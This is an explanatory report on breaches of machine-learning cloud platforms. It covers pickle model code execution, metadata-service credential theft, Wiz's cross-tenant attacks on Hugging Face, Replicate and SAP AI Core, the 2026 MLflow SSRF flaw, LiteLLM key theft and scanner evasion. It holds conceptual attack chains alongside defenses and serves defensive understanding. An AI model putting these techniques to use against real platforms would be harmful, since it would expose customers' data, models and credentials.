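# Unauthorized Access to Machine-Learning Cloud Platforms and the Exposure of Data and Models

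## How machine-learning cloud platforms work and what an intruder can reach

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a company (the provider) rents out a cloud platform that trains, stores or runs machine-learning models. Examples include Amazon SageMaker AI, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. Customers use the platform through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. They are called tenants because many of them share the same machines and software. Unauthorized access consists of API calls that the owner of the data or model never permitted. The calls may come from an outsider or from a tenant who reads or changes what belongs to another tenant (cross-tenant access). In October 2026, criminals stole secrets, billing information and datasets from Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company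 Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

### One project, from upload to endpoint

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts incoming claims letters, and rents SageMaker, a platform from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to build it. The insurer first copies its old letters into a bucket, a named store of files in the cloud. It then sends the platform a request to start a training job. AWS's reference page *create-training-job* lists what the request contains: where the data is, which software to run, which machines to rent, which bucket should receive the result, and a role. A role is an identity with its own permissions, which the platform takes on while it works for the insurer. This one needs permission to read the letters, fetch the training software, write the finished model, and record logs and measurements.

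According to AWS's *Model training*, SageMaker sets up the training machines for the insurer and runs either a built-in algorithm or the insurer's own script inside a container, a packaged program that runs apart from others but shares its host's operating-system kernel (the core that controls the hardware). By default, the platform copies the whole dataset to a disk attached to the training machine at the start of the job, and the same disk holds the resulting model. Anyone who controls the container during the job can therefore reach both the letters and the model.

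When training ends, the platform writes the model weights to the output bucket. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so whoever copies them has the model. AWS says customers can use the resulting files in a machine-learning service other than SageMaker, and a thief could do the same. Many customers fine-tune a large existing model instead of training one from scratch. They often get back an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds only the fine-tuning.

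The insurer can now create an endpoint, an address that sends API requests to a running container, which holds the model and answers them. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, IBM's team of hired attackers, divide a model's life into design, building, testing, deployment and management. (MLOps means running machine learning as a routine operation.) They note that a customer can carry out every phase on a single platform, so one login may give access to the raw data, the training jobs and the model in daily use.

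Requests that start a job, create an endpoint or change somebody's permissions go to the control plane, the part of the platform that creates, configures and authorizes everything else. Sending data to an endpoint for the model to process, such as a letter to be sorted, requires none of those permissions. An intruder who can only call the endpoint gets one answer at a time, but one with enough control-plane permissions can open every storage bucket in the account and create new credentials for later use.

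### The two checks on a request

A credential is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of identity. When the insurer's mail software sends a letter to the endpoint, it signs the request with a credential, which the platform uses to verify the caller's identity. This check is called authentication. According to AWS's *InvokeEndpoint*, a SageMaker endpoint's address does not contain the customer's account number, so the platform determines the account from the token that the caller supplies. Each endpoint belongs to one account and is not public, but the credential keeps strangers out, rather than the secrecy of the address.

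Authorization comes next and determines what the caller may do. AWS's *How IAM works* describes this step for IAM, the identity and access management system that guards AWS accounts. IAM checks the requested action, the resource, the caller's identity and circumstances such as the network address and time against the policies that apply. It denies requests by default. A policy that explicitly allows the action overrides this default, unless another policy sets a narrower limit. An explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides all permissions. For a request from one account to another, a policy in each account must allow it.

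Once a request passes authentication and authorization, the platform sends its entire body to the model's container, which has 60 seconds to respond, and returns the answer to the caller. Neither check limits what a caller with permission to query the model can ask it.

### Three ways past them

The simplest way in is to use a valid credential. Authentication tests possession, so a stolen key works as it did for its owner. Hawkins and Thompson list shared folders, intranet pages, employees' computers and deception of staff among the usual sources. In a research demonstration, they showed how to use such credentials to take models or datasets out of Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML. In the BigML scenario, the key came from a public code repository. Such an attack does not require a defect in the platform. Using credentials that expire quickly limits the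 damage, as does keeping them where others cannot read them. AWS warns customers more than once not to put secrets in a training job's settings, and says that customers are responsible for the consequences.

Giving an identity too many permissions is a different failure, in which authentication and authorization both work as configured but the configuration allows too much. Most of these identities belong to programs. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account as an account that an application or a machine typically uses "rather than a person". A customer can attach one to a machine, and the programs on that machine then act with its permissions. Google Cloud creates some service accounts automatically when a customer switches on a service. It also runs its own, called service agents, which its services use to access a customer's resources on the customer's behalf.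 This puts an identity with access to the customer's files in a place the customer does not manage.

A program needs to prove that it may use the attached account. Leaving a permanent key on the machine would be insecure and, as Datadog Security Labs add, painful to operate. Clouds therefore offer a metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can fetch temporary credentials for itself (Google calls it the metadata server). AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS replaces these credentials automatically before they expire. The weakness is that a program usually only has to be running on the machine to get them. On Google Cloud, any process can by default obtain the service account's token, even one run by a user with almost no rights, according to *Google Cloud Limit metadata server access to specific Windows users or processes* (2021).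 Google Cloud itself documents that the default token carries every scope (a broad limit on which services a token works for) set for the machine's account, although a program can ask for a narrower one.

An attacker who can run code on such a machine does not need to find a key, because the metadata service will issue one. Sometimes the attacker does not even need to run code. AWS warns customers that a program that makes web requests for other people, such as a proxy, may fetch the machine's credentials and pass them on if an outsider can choose the address.

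Limiting an account's permissions reduces what an intruder can reach with it. Google Cloud tells customers to give a service account only the minimum permissions it needs. The insurer's training job has to read one bucket and write to another. If its identity can do only that, an intruder who steals its credentials can reach one project but not the whole company. However, a person with few permissions may be able to start a job under an identity with many, then use the job's code to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. AWS therefore requires a separate permission to assign a role to a training job. Google Cloud applies a similar rule to impersonation, in which one identity acts as another.

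The remaining way in is a flaw that lets an intruder skip a check. A server may answer certain requests without checking who sent them, or may trust a name that an attacker can choose. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine over a network. That code acts with the identity of the program it has taken over, which is why real attacks tend to combine these failures. A bug gives the attacker a foothold on one machine, the metadata service supplies that machine's credentials, and excessive permissions let those credentials open a bucket unrelated to the bug. This movement from one system to the next is called lateral movement. Fixing the bug would stop the chain at the start, but tight permissions would also stop it, and they help against bugs that nobody has found yet.

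### Walls between tenants, and models that are programs

An MLaaS platform runs training scripts and models that its tenants supply. On an ordinary website, a visitor who manages to run code on the server has already broken in, but on an MLaaS platform, running code is the service tenants pay for. The platform's security therefore depends on how well it confines code that the provider did not write.

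Containers are a lightweight way to isolate programs. Each has its own view of files and running programs, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a fault in the kernel or a careless setting can let a program out. A container escape is a breakout that gives an attacker control of the underlying machine and usually of the other containers on it. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to defeat the separate layer of software that keeps virtual machines apart. This extra protection uses some memory and slows programs somewhat, so providers are tempted to skimp on it.

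Many platforms manage their containers with Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs which container, restarts containers that fail and supplies them with settings. The machines it manages form a Kubernetes cluster. A cluster has a control plane, service accounts and a store of secrets separate from those of the surrounding cloud, so administrators can misconfigure the cluster's permissions as well as the cloud's. If two tenants share a cluster, an attacker who escapes from one tenant's container reaches a machine that holds credentials for accessing the cluster's control plane. The risk to the other tenant depends on what those credentials permit and on whose containers run on that machine.

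A saved model that a tenant brings to the platform can contain code, even though it may look like a table of numbers. Pickle, one of the most common formats for saving models in Python, produces a file closer to a script. The Python documentation page *pickle* warns that the module "is not secure" and that malicious files can run arbitrary code when loaded.

Pickle files can run code because pickle is designed to save nearly any Python object, including complicated ones that a program has to rebuild in stages. A pickle file therefore contains a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python, such as fetching a function, calling it with given values, and attaching the result to an object. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a code-based format in *DITTO*. The instructions normally call functions that assemble a model, but an attacker can write a file that calls other functions,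 which run during loading, before anyone uses the model. Data-based formats such as Safetensors prevent this by storing only values in a fixed layout, which is enough for most models because weights are numbers.

Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Downloads of older files add to the exposure. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. That number probably overstates the exposure, since *PickleBall* (2025) notes that publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, and a user may load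 either. A platform that accepts a pickle model from a tenant is accepting a program, so the machine that loads it should hold no credentials worth stealing.

### What there is to take

Training data is often the most sensitive item. The insurer's letters contain names, addresses and medical details of people who never dealt with the platform, and no one can retrieve the copies once they are stolen. Hawkins and Thompson mention health records and other personal data as targets, and add that a coding assistant's training data may include working passwords. They expect thieves to use such data for extortion and to avoid the cost of collecting it themselves. An intruder with write access can also alter the data, and therefore the model trained on it.

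The main loss when weights are stolen is the money spent on training, since a competitor can get the result without paying for it. Some models are also valuable only while nobody else has them, such as Hawkins and Thompson's example of a model that predicts commodity prices. A thief can run a copied model on private machines, where the owner cannot limit its use or withdraw it. An adapter is small and quick to copy. It is useless without the large model it modifies, but if that model is free to download, the adapter is the only private part.

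The prompts that users send to a model and the outputs they get back pass through the endpoint and may remain in logs. For the insurer, these are this week's letters, while the training set held last year's. An intruder can also use stored secrets, such as the password of a database that the training job reads, to get into systems outside the platform. The owner has to find and replace each secret before those systems are safe again.

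Computing time is the only asset whose theft shows up on the victim's bill. Using stolen credentials to run hosted language models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organizations before they cut off access.

An intruder with access to storage can copy a weights file and have an exact copy of the model. An attacker can also learn about a model by querying it, without access to any file. Hawkins and Thompson distinguish their own method, which uses stolen credentials, from earlier research that reconstructed BigML models from their predictions. For a very simple model, the reconstruction can be perfect. If the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant, there are eleven unknown numbers, and eleven well-chosen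 queries give the equations needed to solve for them. A large language model has billions of weights and can't be solved so easily, so an attacker usually resorts to distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The second model imitates the first but has different weights. Queries can also expose training data if the model repeats pieces of it in its answers. Tighter bucket permissions don't prevent either kind of leak, because the attacker may be a paying customer whose every request passes both checks. Providers instead limit how many queries a customer can make and how much detail each answer reveals.

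## Uploaded models that attacked their hosts: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, 2024

Wiz, a cloud security company, spent about a year testing whether one customer of a machine-learning platform could reach another customer's property. In 2024 it published successful attacks on three platforms: Hugging Face, which runs many of the models that people share on its site; Replicate, a startup that hosts models behind an API; and SAP AI Core, the machine-learning service of the German business-software company SAP. In each of these research demonstrations, the researchers started with an ordinary customer's account, reported what they found, and published after the provider had fixed it.

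### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Inference API let people run a shared model on new input without installing it, so Hugging Face had to load strangers' models on its own machines. The company scanned uploaded pickle files and put a warning on those that looked dangerous, but Wiz found that the platform would run them anyway, because many users still depended on the format.

The researchers copied GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, and altered the copy so that loading it would give them a remote command line. They uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request. The platform loaded the file and ran their code.

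At this point the researchers controlled only their own container, which ran in a Kubernetes pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address. The pod ran on a node (a machine in the cluster) in AWS, and the node had access to a metadata service. Nothing stopped the pod from calling that service too, so the researchers obtained the node's credentials.

AWS lets a node exchange such credentials for a Kubernetes token, because every node has to ask the cluster's control plane which pods to run. The exchange requires the cluster's name, which the researchers could not guess, but the node's role had a default permission to list machines, and a label on the machines contained the name. With the token, the researchers could list the cluster's pods and read secrets associated with their own pod. Wiz says this proved that lateral movement was possible. It adds that secrets in a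 shared environment often lead to other tenants' data.

Blocking the pod's access to the metadata service would have stopped the attack at that point. Wiz recommended using the newer version of AWS's metadata service with a hop limit, which caps how many network steps a response can travel. With a limit of one, the response normally reaches the node but expires before reaching a container inside it.

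The researchers found another path through Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications. A user supplies a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building a container image, the packaged file from which a container starts. Code in the finished application ran in a tightly restricted environment, but a Dockerfile can also run commands during the build, and the build system was connected to an internal registry where the platform stored finished images. The registry also held other customers' images and did not limit each build to its own, so the researchers could download or overwrite any image. An attacker could have replaced another customer's image to put hostile code into that customer's application without accessing the customer's account. Wiz advised providers to require authentication even for internal registries.

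How far the researchers went into other customers' files is harder to establish. In the original post, Wiz mostly describes what an attacker could have done. Wiz later wrote in its incident database that the team did achieve cross-tenant access to models, Spaces and datasets, and Holmes, in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*, reports two Wiz executives' claim that they could open and edit private models. The published steps cover code execution, the node's identity, the secrets and the write access to the registry, but not opening a particular customer's model.

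Wiz published its findings on April 4, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Wiz does not say when it reported them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had "significantly" segmented the areas where models run. It did not say whether anyone else had used the flaws.

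### Replicate

Replicate's customers upload models as containers in a format called Cog, which bundles a model with its software and a small web server. A hostile customer doesn't need pickle to run code, because the upload is already a program. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack in which the researchers uploaded their own container and ran code in it as root, the user with the most rights.

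The route they had taken at Hugging Face was closed at Replicate. Their pod had no Kubernetes service account, and their container lacked the privileges that would have made it easy to reach the node. But they noticed an open network connection that belonged to a program they couldn't see. Containers in the same pod share a network even when their programs are hidden from each other, and a neighboring container was using the connection to reach Redis, an in-memory database. Replicate used this database as a queue for requests from many customers.

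Redis required a password, which the researchers could not find. But it checks the password when a connection opens and accepts later commands on that connection without checking again. The traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it, and their container had raw access to the network, so they could insert their own commands into the neighbor's session. Encryption would have prevented both, since nobody can read or forge messages without the session's keys.

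Each entry in the queue held the customer's prompt, identifiers for the model, some data about the customer, and a web address to notify when the result was ready. The researchers submitted a request from a second account they owned and changed the request's notification address to a server they controlled. The server received the prompt and then the model's output, and the researchers showed that it could also change the output.

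That test proved cross-tenant access without exposing a stranger's data. Because the queue served many customers, an attacker could have done the same to their prompts and results. Wiz adds that an attacker could have queried customers' private models, but it does not claim to have copied any weights.

Replicate published its own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, under the usernames nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The neighboring container ran a program called director, which gives the model its instructions and is trusted to communicate with the rest of Replicate. The company had separated director from the untrusted model but had missed that they shared a network. It knew director's traffic needed encryption but had put off the work because it believed the network isolation gave it more time.

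Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate removed raw network access from all model containers on February 2, less than a day after Wiz advised it to. This was enough to block the attack. Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since February 20. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. nickstenning and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of exploitation and no evidence that anyone besides Wiz knew of the flaw. Commands inserted into director's connection would probably have looked like director's own, so finding no traces is only moderately reassuring.

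### SAP AI Core

Companies use SAP AI Core to train models on business data, and many give it keys to the clouds and databases that hold the data. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers with a customer's basic permissions submitted a workflow, a file that tells the platform which containers to run. As SAP intended, they could run any code in the resulting pod.

The pod could reach very little at first. Its traffic had to pass through a proxy belonging to Istio, software that manages traffic inside a cluster. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* likens Istio to a firewall. SAP also ran an admission controller, a program that reviews a pod's settings before the pod starts. It blocked requests to run as root but allowed two other settings that it should have blocked. One let the customer's container inspect the proxy's running programs, where the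 researchers found a token for Istio's central server. The other let the researchers choose any user number except root's, including the one the proxy ran under.

Istio exempts its proxy from the traffic rules because the proxy's outgoing traffic would otherwise loop back into it. The exemption applied to any process running under the proxy's user ID, so the researchers' code became exempt when it ran under the same ID. SAP could have prevented this by not letting customers use that ID, or by also enforcing the restrictions outside the pod.

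With the internal network open to them, the researchers found services that did not ask who was calling:

- A log server returned its configuration, which contained AWS keys to a bucket of logs. Some came from customers' pods and others from SAP's own services. SAP said the latter were not sensitive.
- Six file shares let anyone on the network read and change their contents. They held code and training datasets in folders labeled with customer numbers.
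- Tiller, the server component of an old version of the software installer Helm, accepted commands without authentication, as it does by default. It disclosed passwords for SAP's internal image registry and its store of software packages, with permission to write as well as read.

Tiller installs software on the cluster. The researchers used it to install a package that created a pod with administrator rights, which gave them control of the whole cluster. An attacker with that control could have entered other customers' pods, stolen their models, datasets and code, or tampered with their models' answers.

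An administrator could also read the keys that customers had stored. The researchers used a query to retrieve their own account's keys in readable form, including credentials for AWS, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, which hosts container images. An attacker who stole such keys from a real customer would also gain access to systems outside AI Core. The same query returned an SAP key to a registry on Google Cloud, and the researchers confirmed that it allowed reading and writing.

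Wiz reported its findings to SAP on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets on February 16, but on February 28 Wiz reported that it had bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP completed its fixes on May 15, and Wiz published its findings on July 17. Wiz said that SAP acknowledged the fixes on its website and that no customer data was compromised.

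Wiz researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson described the work differently that August in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024): "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". The two statements are consistent only if "compromised" means that someone hostile took or misused the data. Customers should read the assurance in that narrower sense, because the researchers had at least listed other companies' folders.

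### Isolation from hostile code

The three platforms run customers' code as a service, so they could control only what the attackers' code could reach. Wiz generally calls its methods container escape techniques, but none of the steps it published exploits a kernel flaw. The attacks worked because the provider had left a metadata service, a registry, a neighboring container's connection or an open file share within the code's reach.

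Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants, partly because providers tend to misconfigure them. The three cases support the point about misconfiguration better than the broader claim. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine protects against kernel flaws, but a metadata service that provides the node's credentials to a container will also provide them to a virtual machine if the provider lets it connect. Any machine on SAP's internal network could have opened its file shares.

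In *SAPwned*, Wiz partly blames Kubernetes, which links the provider's control plane to customers' programs through shared machines, identities and APIs, and separates them on the network only by software rules. One overlooked setting can then undo the separation. A provider can prepare for this by assuming that a customer's code will get past the outer barrier and making every internal service require a credential that the customer doesn't have. Wiz estimates that this could have reduced the takeover at SAP to a minor incident. Replicate's queue did require a credential, but the researchers used a session that was already logged in, so the connection needed protection too.

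### Safer file formats

Hugging Face released Safetensors, the format that stores only values, in September 2022, well before Wiz's attack. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the format's original purpose was to prevent hidden code. In April 2026 the company contributed the format to that foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, the main software library for building models.

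Pickle use has declined slowly. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models, according to *PickleBall*. The 9.3% that Qin and colleagues found covers only popular repositories created since July 2025, so pickle seems to be less common among new models while old pickle models stay in use. Developers have reported loading errors and worse performance from models converted to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025).

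A platform that must accept pickle files can restrict what they may do. PyTorch's weights-only loader, now its default, allows only a short list of harmless functions, but this also blocks some legitimate models. *PickleBall* checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would refuse. Some software libraries switch the loader off to keep their models working, which leaves users unprotected. *PickleBall*'s own system builds a separate list of allowed functions for each library from that library's source code. In a test, the system loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious models.

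A model file that contains no code can still be unsafe to load. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied tools that are advertised as secure and restore a complete model, including its structure, from a single file. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run arbitrary code, some of them in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library. Such tools rebuild working software from a written description, and a mistake in that process can give the file's author control. Safetensors avoids this part of the problem by storing only weights, but the program that uses them must then come from somewhere else.

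That program matters as much to a host as the weights do. Wiz found four ways in, and only the Inference API attack used pickle. The other three used a Dockerfile, a Cog container and a training workflow, which all exist to run a customer's code, so a complete ban on pickle would not have stopped them.

### How often malicious models get past scanners

Many scanners check a model file against a list of known dangerous functions, so they miss any that are not on the list. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, a security company that found two malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, described the site's Picklescan tool as such a blacklist in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Scanners also have bugs. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three flaws in Picklescan that let malicious models through, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for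 severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.

In the largest of these tests, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, ran 3,000 malicious models through five openly available defenses, including PyTorch's loader. The defenses missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. That average hides large differences, as a comparison with *PickleBall* shows for the three tools that both works tested:

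| Tool | Malicious models missed, *PickleBall* | Harmless models flagged or blocked, *PickleBall* | Malicious models missed, Pradhan and colleagues | Harmless models flagged or blocked, Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (inspects the file) | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| ModelTracer (loads the file and watches it) | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |

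ModelScan did far better than ModelTracer on one set of malicious models and far worse on the other, so a provider could not rely on the miss rate of either. Pradhan and colleagues designed their models to evade scanners, so their results show what a capable attacker can do but do not measure what share of ordinary malware gets through. Their attacks also require the victim to install or download something besides the model, which a hosting platform may not allow. But an attacker who wants to break into a platform has good reason to test a file against the public scanners before uploading it.

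Fickling, the scanner described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), caught all 3,000 malicious models in the same experiment. But it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, too many for a site with millions of models to review. Hugging Face now uses five scanners, including one from VirusTotal (2025), which announced the collaboration that October. Pradhan and colleagues tried three types of attack, and one got past all five scanners. Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) propose replacing fixed lists with a scanner that uses machine learning to recognize malicious files, though an attacker can adapt to that too.

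Scanning can still warn people who download models, and it catches careless attacks. It did not stop Wiz at Hugging Face, where the platform would run even files that its scanner had marked as dangerous. A host could refuse marked files, but a model of the type that got past all five of Hugging Face's scanners would not be marked. The machine that loads models therefore needs the same isolation whether or not the host refuses marked files.

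### Changes since 2024

The specific flaws have been fixed, but the platforms still run their customers' code. Hugging Face considered banning pickle but kept it for the time being, with scans, warnings and stronger isolation where models run. It also adopted Wiz's products to monitor its cloud for misconfigurations. These measures addressed what Wiz had found but did not rule out other intrusions. TechTarget reports that in June 2024 the company detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens. Intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

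Replicate faced a second test when Wiz used a flaw in Nvidia's container software for GPUs against several clouds, according to a summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). The summary reports that Replicate detected the activity and exposed only limited data, while another provider lost control of its entire service. SAP fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by May 2024, according to Wiz's timeline, which doesn't explain how the company changed the design of its internal network.

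## MLflow, 2026: from a server flaw to stolen credentials, datasets and models

In August 2026, attackers tried to obtain machine credentials from MLflow servers without having an account or running code there. At Hugging Face, Wiz had to run code on a machine before it could request the same kind of credentials. MLflow is free software for tracking machine-learning work. Its website lists Meta, Accenture and Microsoft among its users, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026).

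### What an MLflow server holds

If the insurer's team trains forty versions of its claims sorter, MLflow records each version's settings and test scores and stores the finished models. Its model registry tracks the versions so the team knows which one is in use.

The records fit in a small database, but model files can be very large, so companies often keep the files in a bucket. The server then needs permission to read and write that bucket. It may read a key from its environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, or fetch temporary credentials from the metadata service of the machine it runs on.

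MLflow does not require a login unless the owner switches one on, so a server on the open internet with default settings lets anyone access a company's models. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, notes that the built-in login would have kept strangers from using the flaw described below. An earlier flaw, fixed in version 3.11.0, let anyone who could use a default server make it send the keys in its environment variables to an address of their choice, according to Rapid7.

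### Server-side request forgery

A metadata service answers only programs on its own machine, so an attacker elsewhere on the internet cannot contact it directly. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send. If that server runs on the same machine as the metadata service, the service returns the credentials to it. To steal them, the attacker also needs a way to see the reply. AWS's warning about proxies, mentioned earlier, describes the same danger.

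MLflow's webhooks supplied both. A webhook is an address that a program notifies when something happens, such as when someone registers a new model. The user chooses the address, and MLflow's test function sends it a trial message and shows the user the reply. This is a reasonable way for trusted colleagues to check that notifications work, but on a server without a login, anyone can use it.

The developers knew of the danger. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2393* describes an earlier flaw in which MLflow accepted any webhook address without checking it. Version 3.10.0 added a guard that looked up the address and rejected it if it belonged to an internal network. But the guard checked only the address the user entered. Web servers can answer a request with a redirect, which is an instruction to try a different address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore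 enter a public address that redirected MLflow to the metadata service.

The guard's second weakness was that MLflow looked up the address once for the check and again when connecting, so an attacker who controlled the domain name could return a different address the second time. According to the MLflow advisory reproduced in Endor Labs' *MLflow*, version 3.15.0 fixes both problems by checking the machine MLflow has connected to before sending it anything. Each redirect opens a new connection, which goes through the same check.

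### The attacks of August 2026

The public CVE catalog of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2026-64849. A researcher using the name freeman-bb reported it privately to MLflow on June 12, 2026. Another, AUTHENSOR, independently found it and reported it in a public issue on June 26, so attackers could have read about it almost two months before it had a CVE number. The catalog entry, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), appeared on August 17 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It lists every version before 3.15.0 as affected, while Rapid7's later description narrows this to versions from 3.3.0 onward.

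The security company watchTowr, quoted in SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, said attacks began within hours of the CVE assignment. On August 19, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited and urged federal agencies to patch it within two weeks.

watchTowr said that attackers were using the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". The evidence it described to Cyber Daily is narrower. It came from honeypots, decoy servers set up to record attacks, and showed attempts to extract credentials from cloud-hosted systems. A honeypot shows what attackers are looking for, but it has no real customer data to lose. The attacks were real, then, but watchTowr did not name a victim or say how many working credentials anyone had obtained.

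Whether an attempt succeeded also depended on the cloud provider. AWS's newer metadata service requires a session token, which a program must first obtain with a type of web request that MLflow's webhooks do not send. Google Cloud and Azure ignore metadata requests that lack a particular header, which an attacker could not add. Credentials were therefore probably at risk mainly on AWS machines that still accepted the older kind of request. The published test could not confirm this, because it used a local stand-in for the secret instead of a cloud deployment. On any cloud, the flaw still exposed internal services that answer a plain request. A variant let the attacker send data to such services without seeing the reply, which is enough to shut some of them down.

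### From a credential to datasets and models

Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that the worst case after a theft from MLflow begins with an overly privileged identity, which could give an attacker access to storage, secrets, other workloads and the cloud's management APIs.

The demonstrations by Hawkins and Thompson show what can follow on platforms that train and host models. Their BigML scenario, mentioned earlier, started with a key in public code. The other two start with an attack on an employee:

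- On Azure Machine Learning, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login that the attacker has started. Microsoft then issues the attacker an access token in the data scientist's name.
- On Vertex AI, the attacker gets a remote-control program onto an employee's computer, gains higher privileges in the company network and moves to the computer of a machine-learning engineer. Google Cloud's command-line tool has left access tokens there.

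From then on, the attacker uses the platform as a legitimate user would. The API lets them list projects, list the datasets and models in each one, and download them. On Vertex AI, the researchers' tool first exported a model to a bucket to which the stolen token gave access, then copied the files from there. Every request passed authentication and authorization, and the platform had no direct way to detect that the person making it was unauthorized.

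Hawkins and Thompson also demonstrated tampering with training data, known as data poisoning. If an attacker relabeled a few thousand of the insurer's fraudulent claims as routine, a model trained on that data would classify similar claims as routine, and the insurer might not notice until long after training. Replacing a stored pickle model with a malicious one would also let the attacker run code on every machine that later loads it.

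Hawkins and Thompson released their tool, MLOKit, so that companies could rehearse these attacks and learn to detect them. They found few public rules for detecting misuse of such platforms. Misuse is hard to detect because a thief downloading ten models may look much like an engineer moving them to another project.

The evidence for the two halves of the chain is different. watchTowr observed real attackers trying to obtain credentials, while X-Force's demonstrations start with a person's stolen credential. An MLflow server uses a machine's credential instead, which may not have permission to list anything in Azure Machine Learning or Vertex AI. But if the server keeps its models in a bucket, that credential can probably read the bucket, and the attacker could then copy the models through the cloud's ordinary storage API.

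### LiteLLM: a gateway full of keys

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion in which attackers stole keys. The target was LiteLLM, a gateway between a company's programs and the providers of the models they use. A program sends its request to the gateway, which adds the provider's key and forwards the request. The company therefore does not need to put provider keys in every program, but it stores them together in the gateway. The gateway may also hold a master key that controls it, and records of the virtual keys it issues to its users.

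Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders came in through the gateway, which was exposed to the internet. The evidence fits a combination of two flaws that together allow remote code execution without a credential. One let a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing connections to outside tools. The other, in the web software LiteLLM is built on, could let an attacker bypass the login in some configurations.

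The attackers' code first read the gateway's environment variables, picked out values that looked like keys or passwords, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. One of these values was the address and login for the gateway's database, hosted on Azure. The code used it to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, which could also contain provider keys. The attackers needed no further flaw for this lateral movement, because the gateway needs the same login to operate normally.

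The intruders also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, removed rival miners from the machine, and added their own key so they could return. Microsoft does not say who the victim was or what happened to the stolen keys, though criminals resell access to hosted models.

Microsoft investigated two similar intrusions. In RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions from a company's documents, attackers altered the program to send them every provider key entered from then on. Replacing the keys would not have helped, since the altered program could capture the new ones too. Several days earlier, the server had fetched an address supplied by the attackers, possibly as a test for SSRF. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, attackers probably bypassed the login. They then read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine and started mining.

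A company could also lose its keys without exposing a gateway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attackers tampered with a release of LiteLLM. Installing that release was enough to run code that searched the computer for OpenAI, Anthropic and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

### How many systems are exposed

Anyone can scan the internet for servers that respond like a known AI program. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at the privacy company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before anything else.

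The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers, because many programs show a page to anyone but require a key for real requests. A scan that stops at the first page cannot distinguish these servers from open ones. It also counts empty test installations and may count honeypots, which are built to look like careless owners' servers. But it misses servers inside company networks, which an intruder who has entered some other way can still reach.

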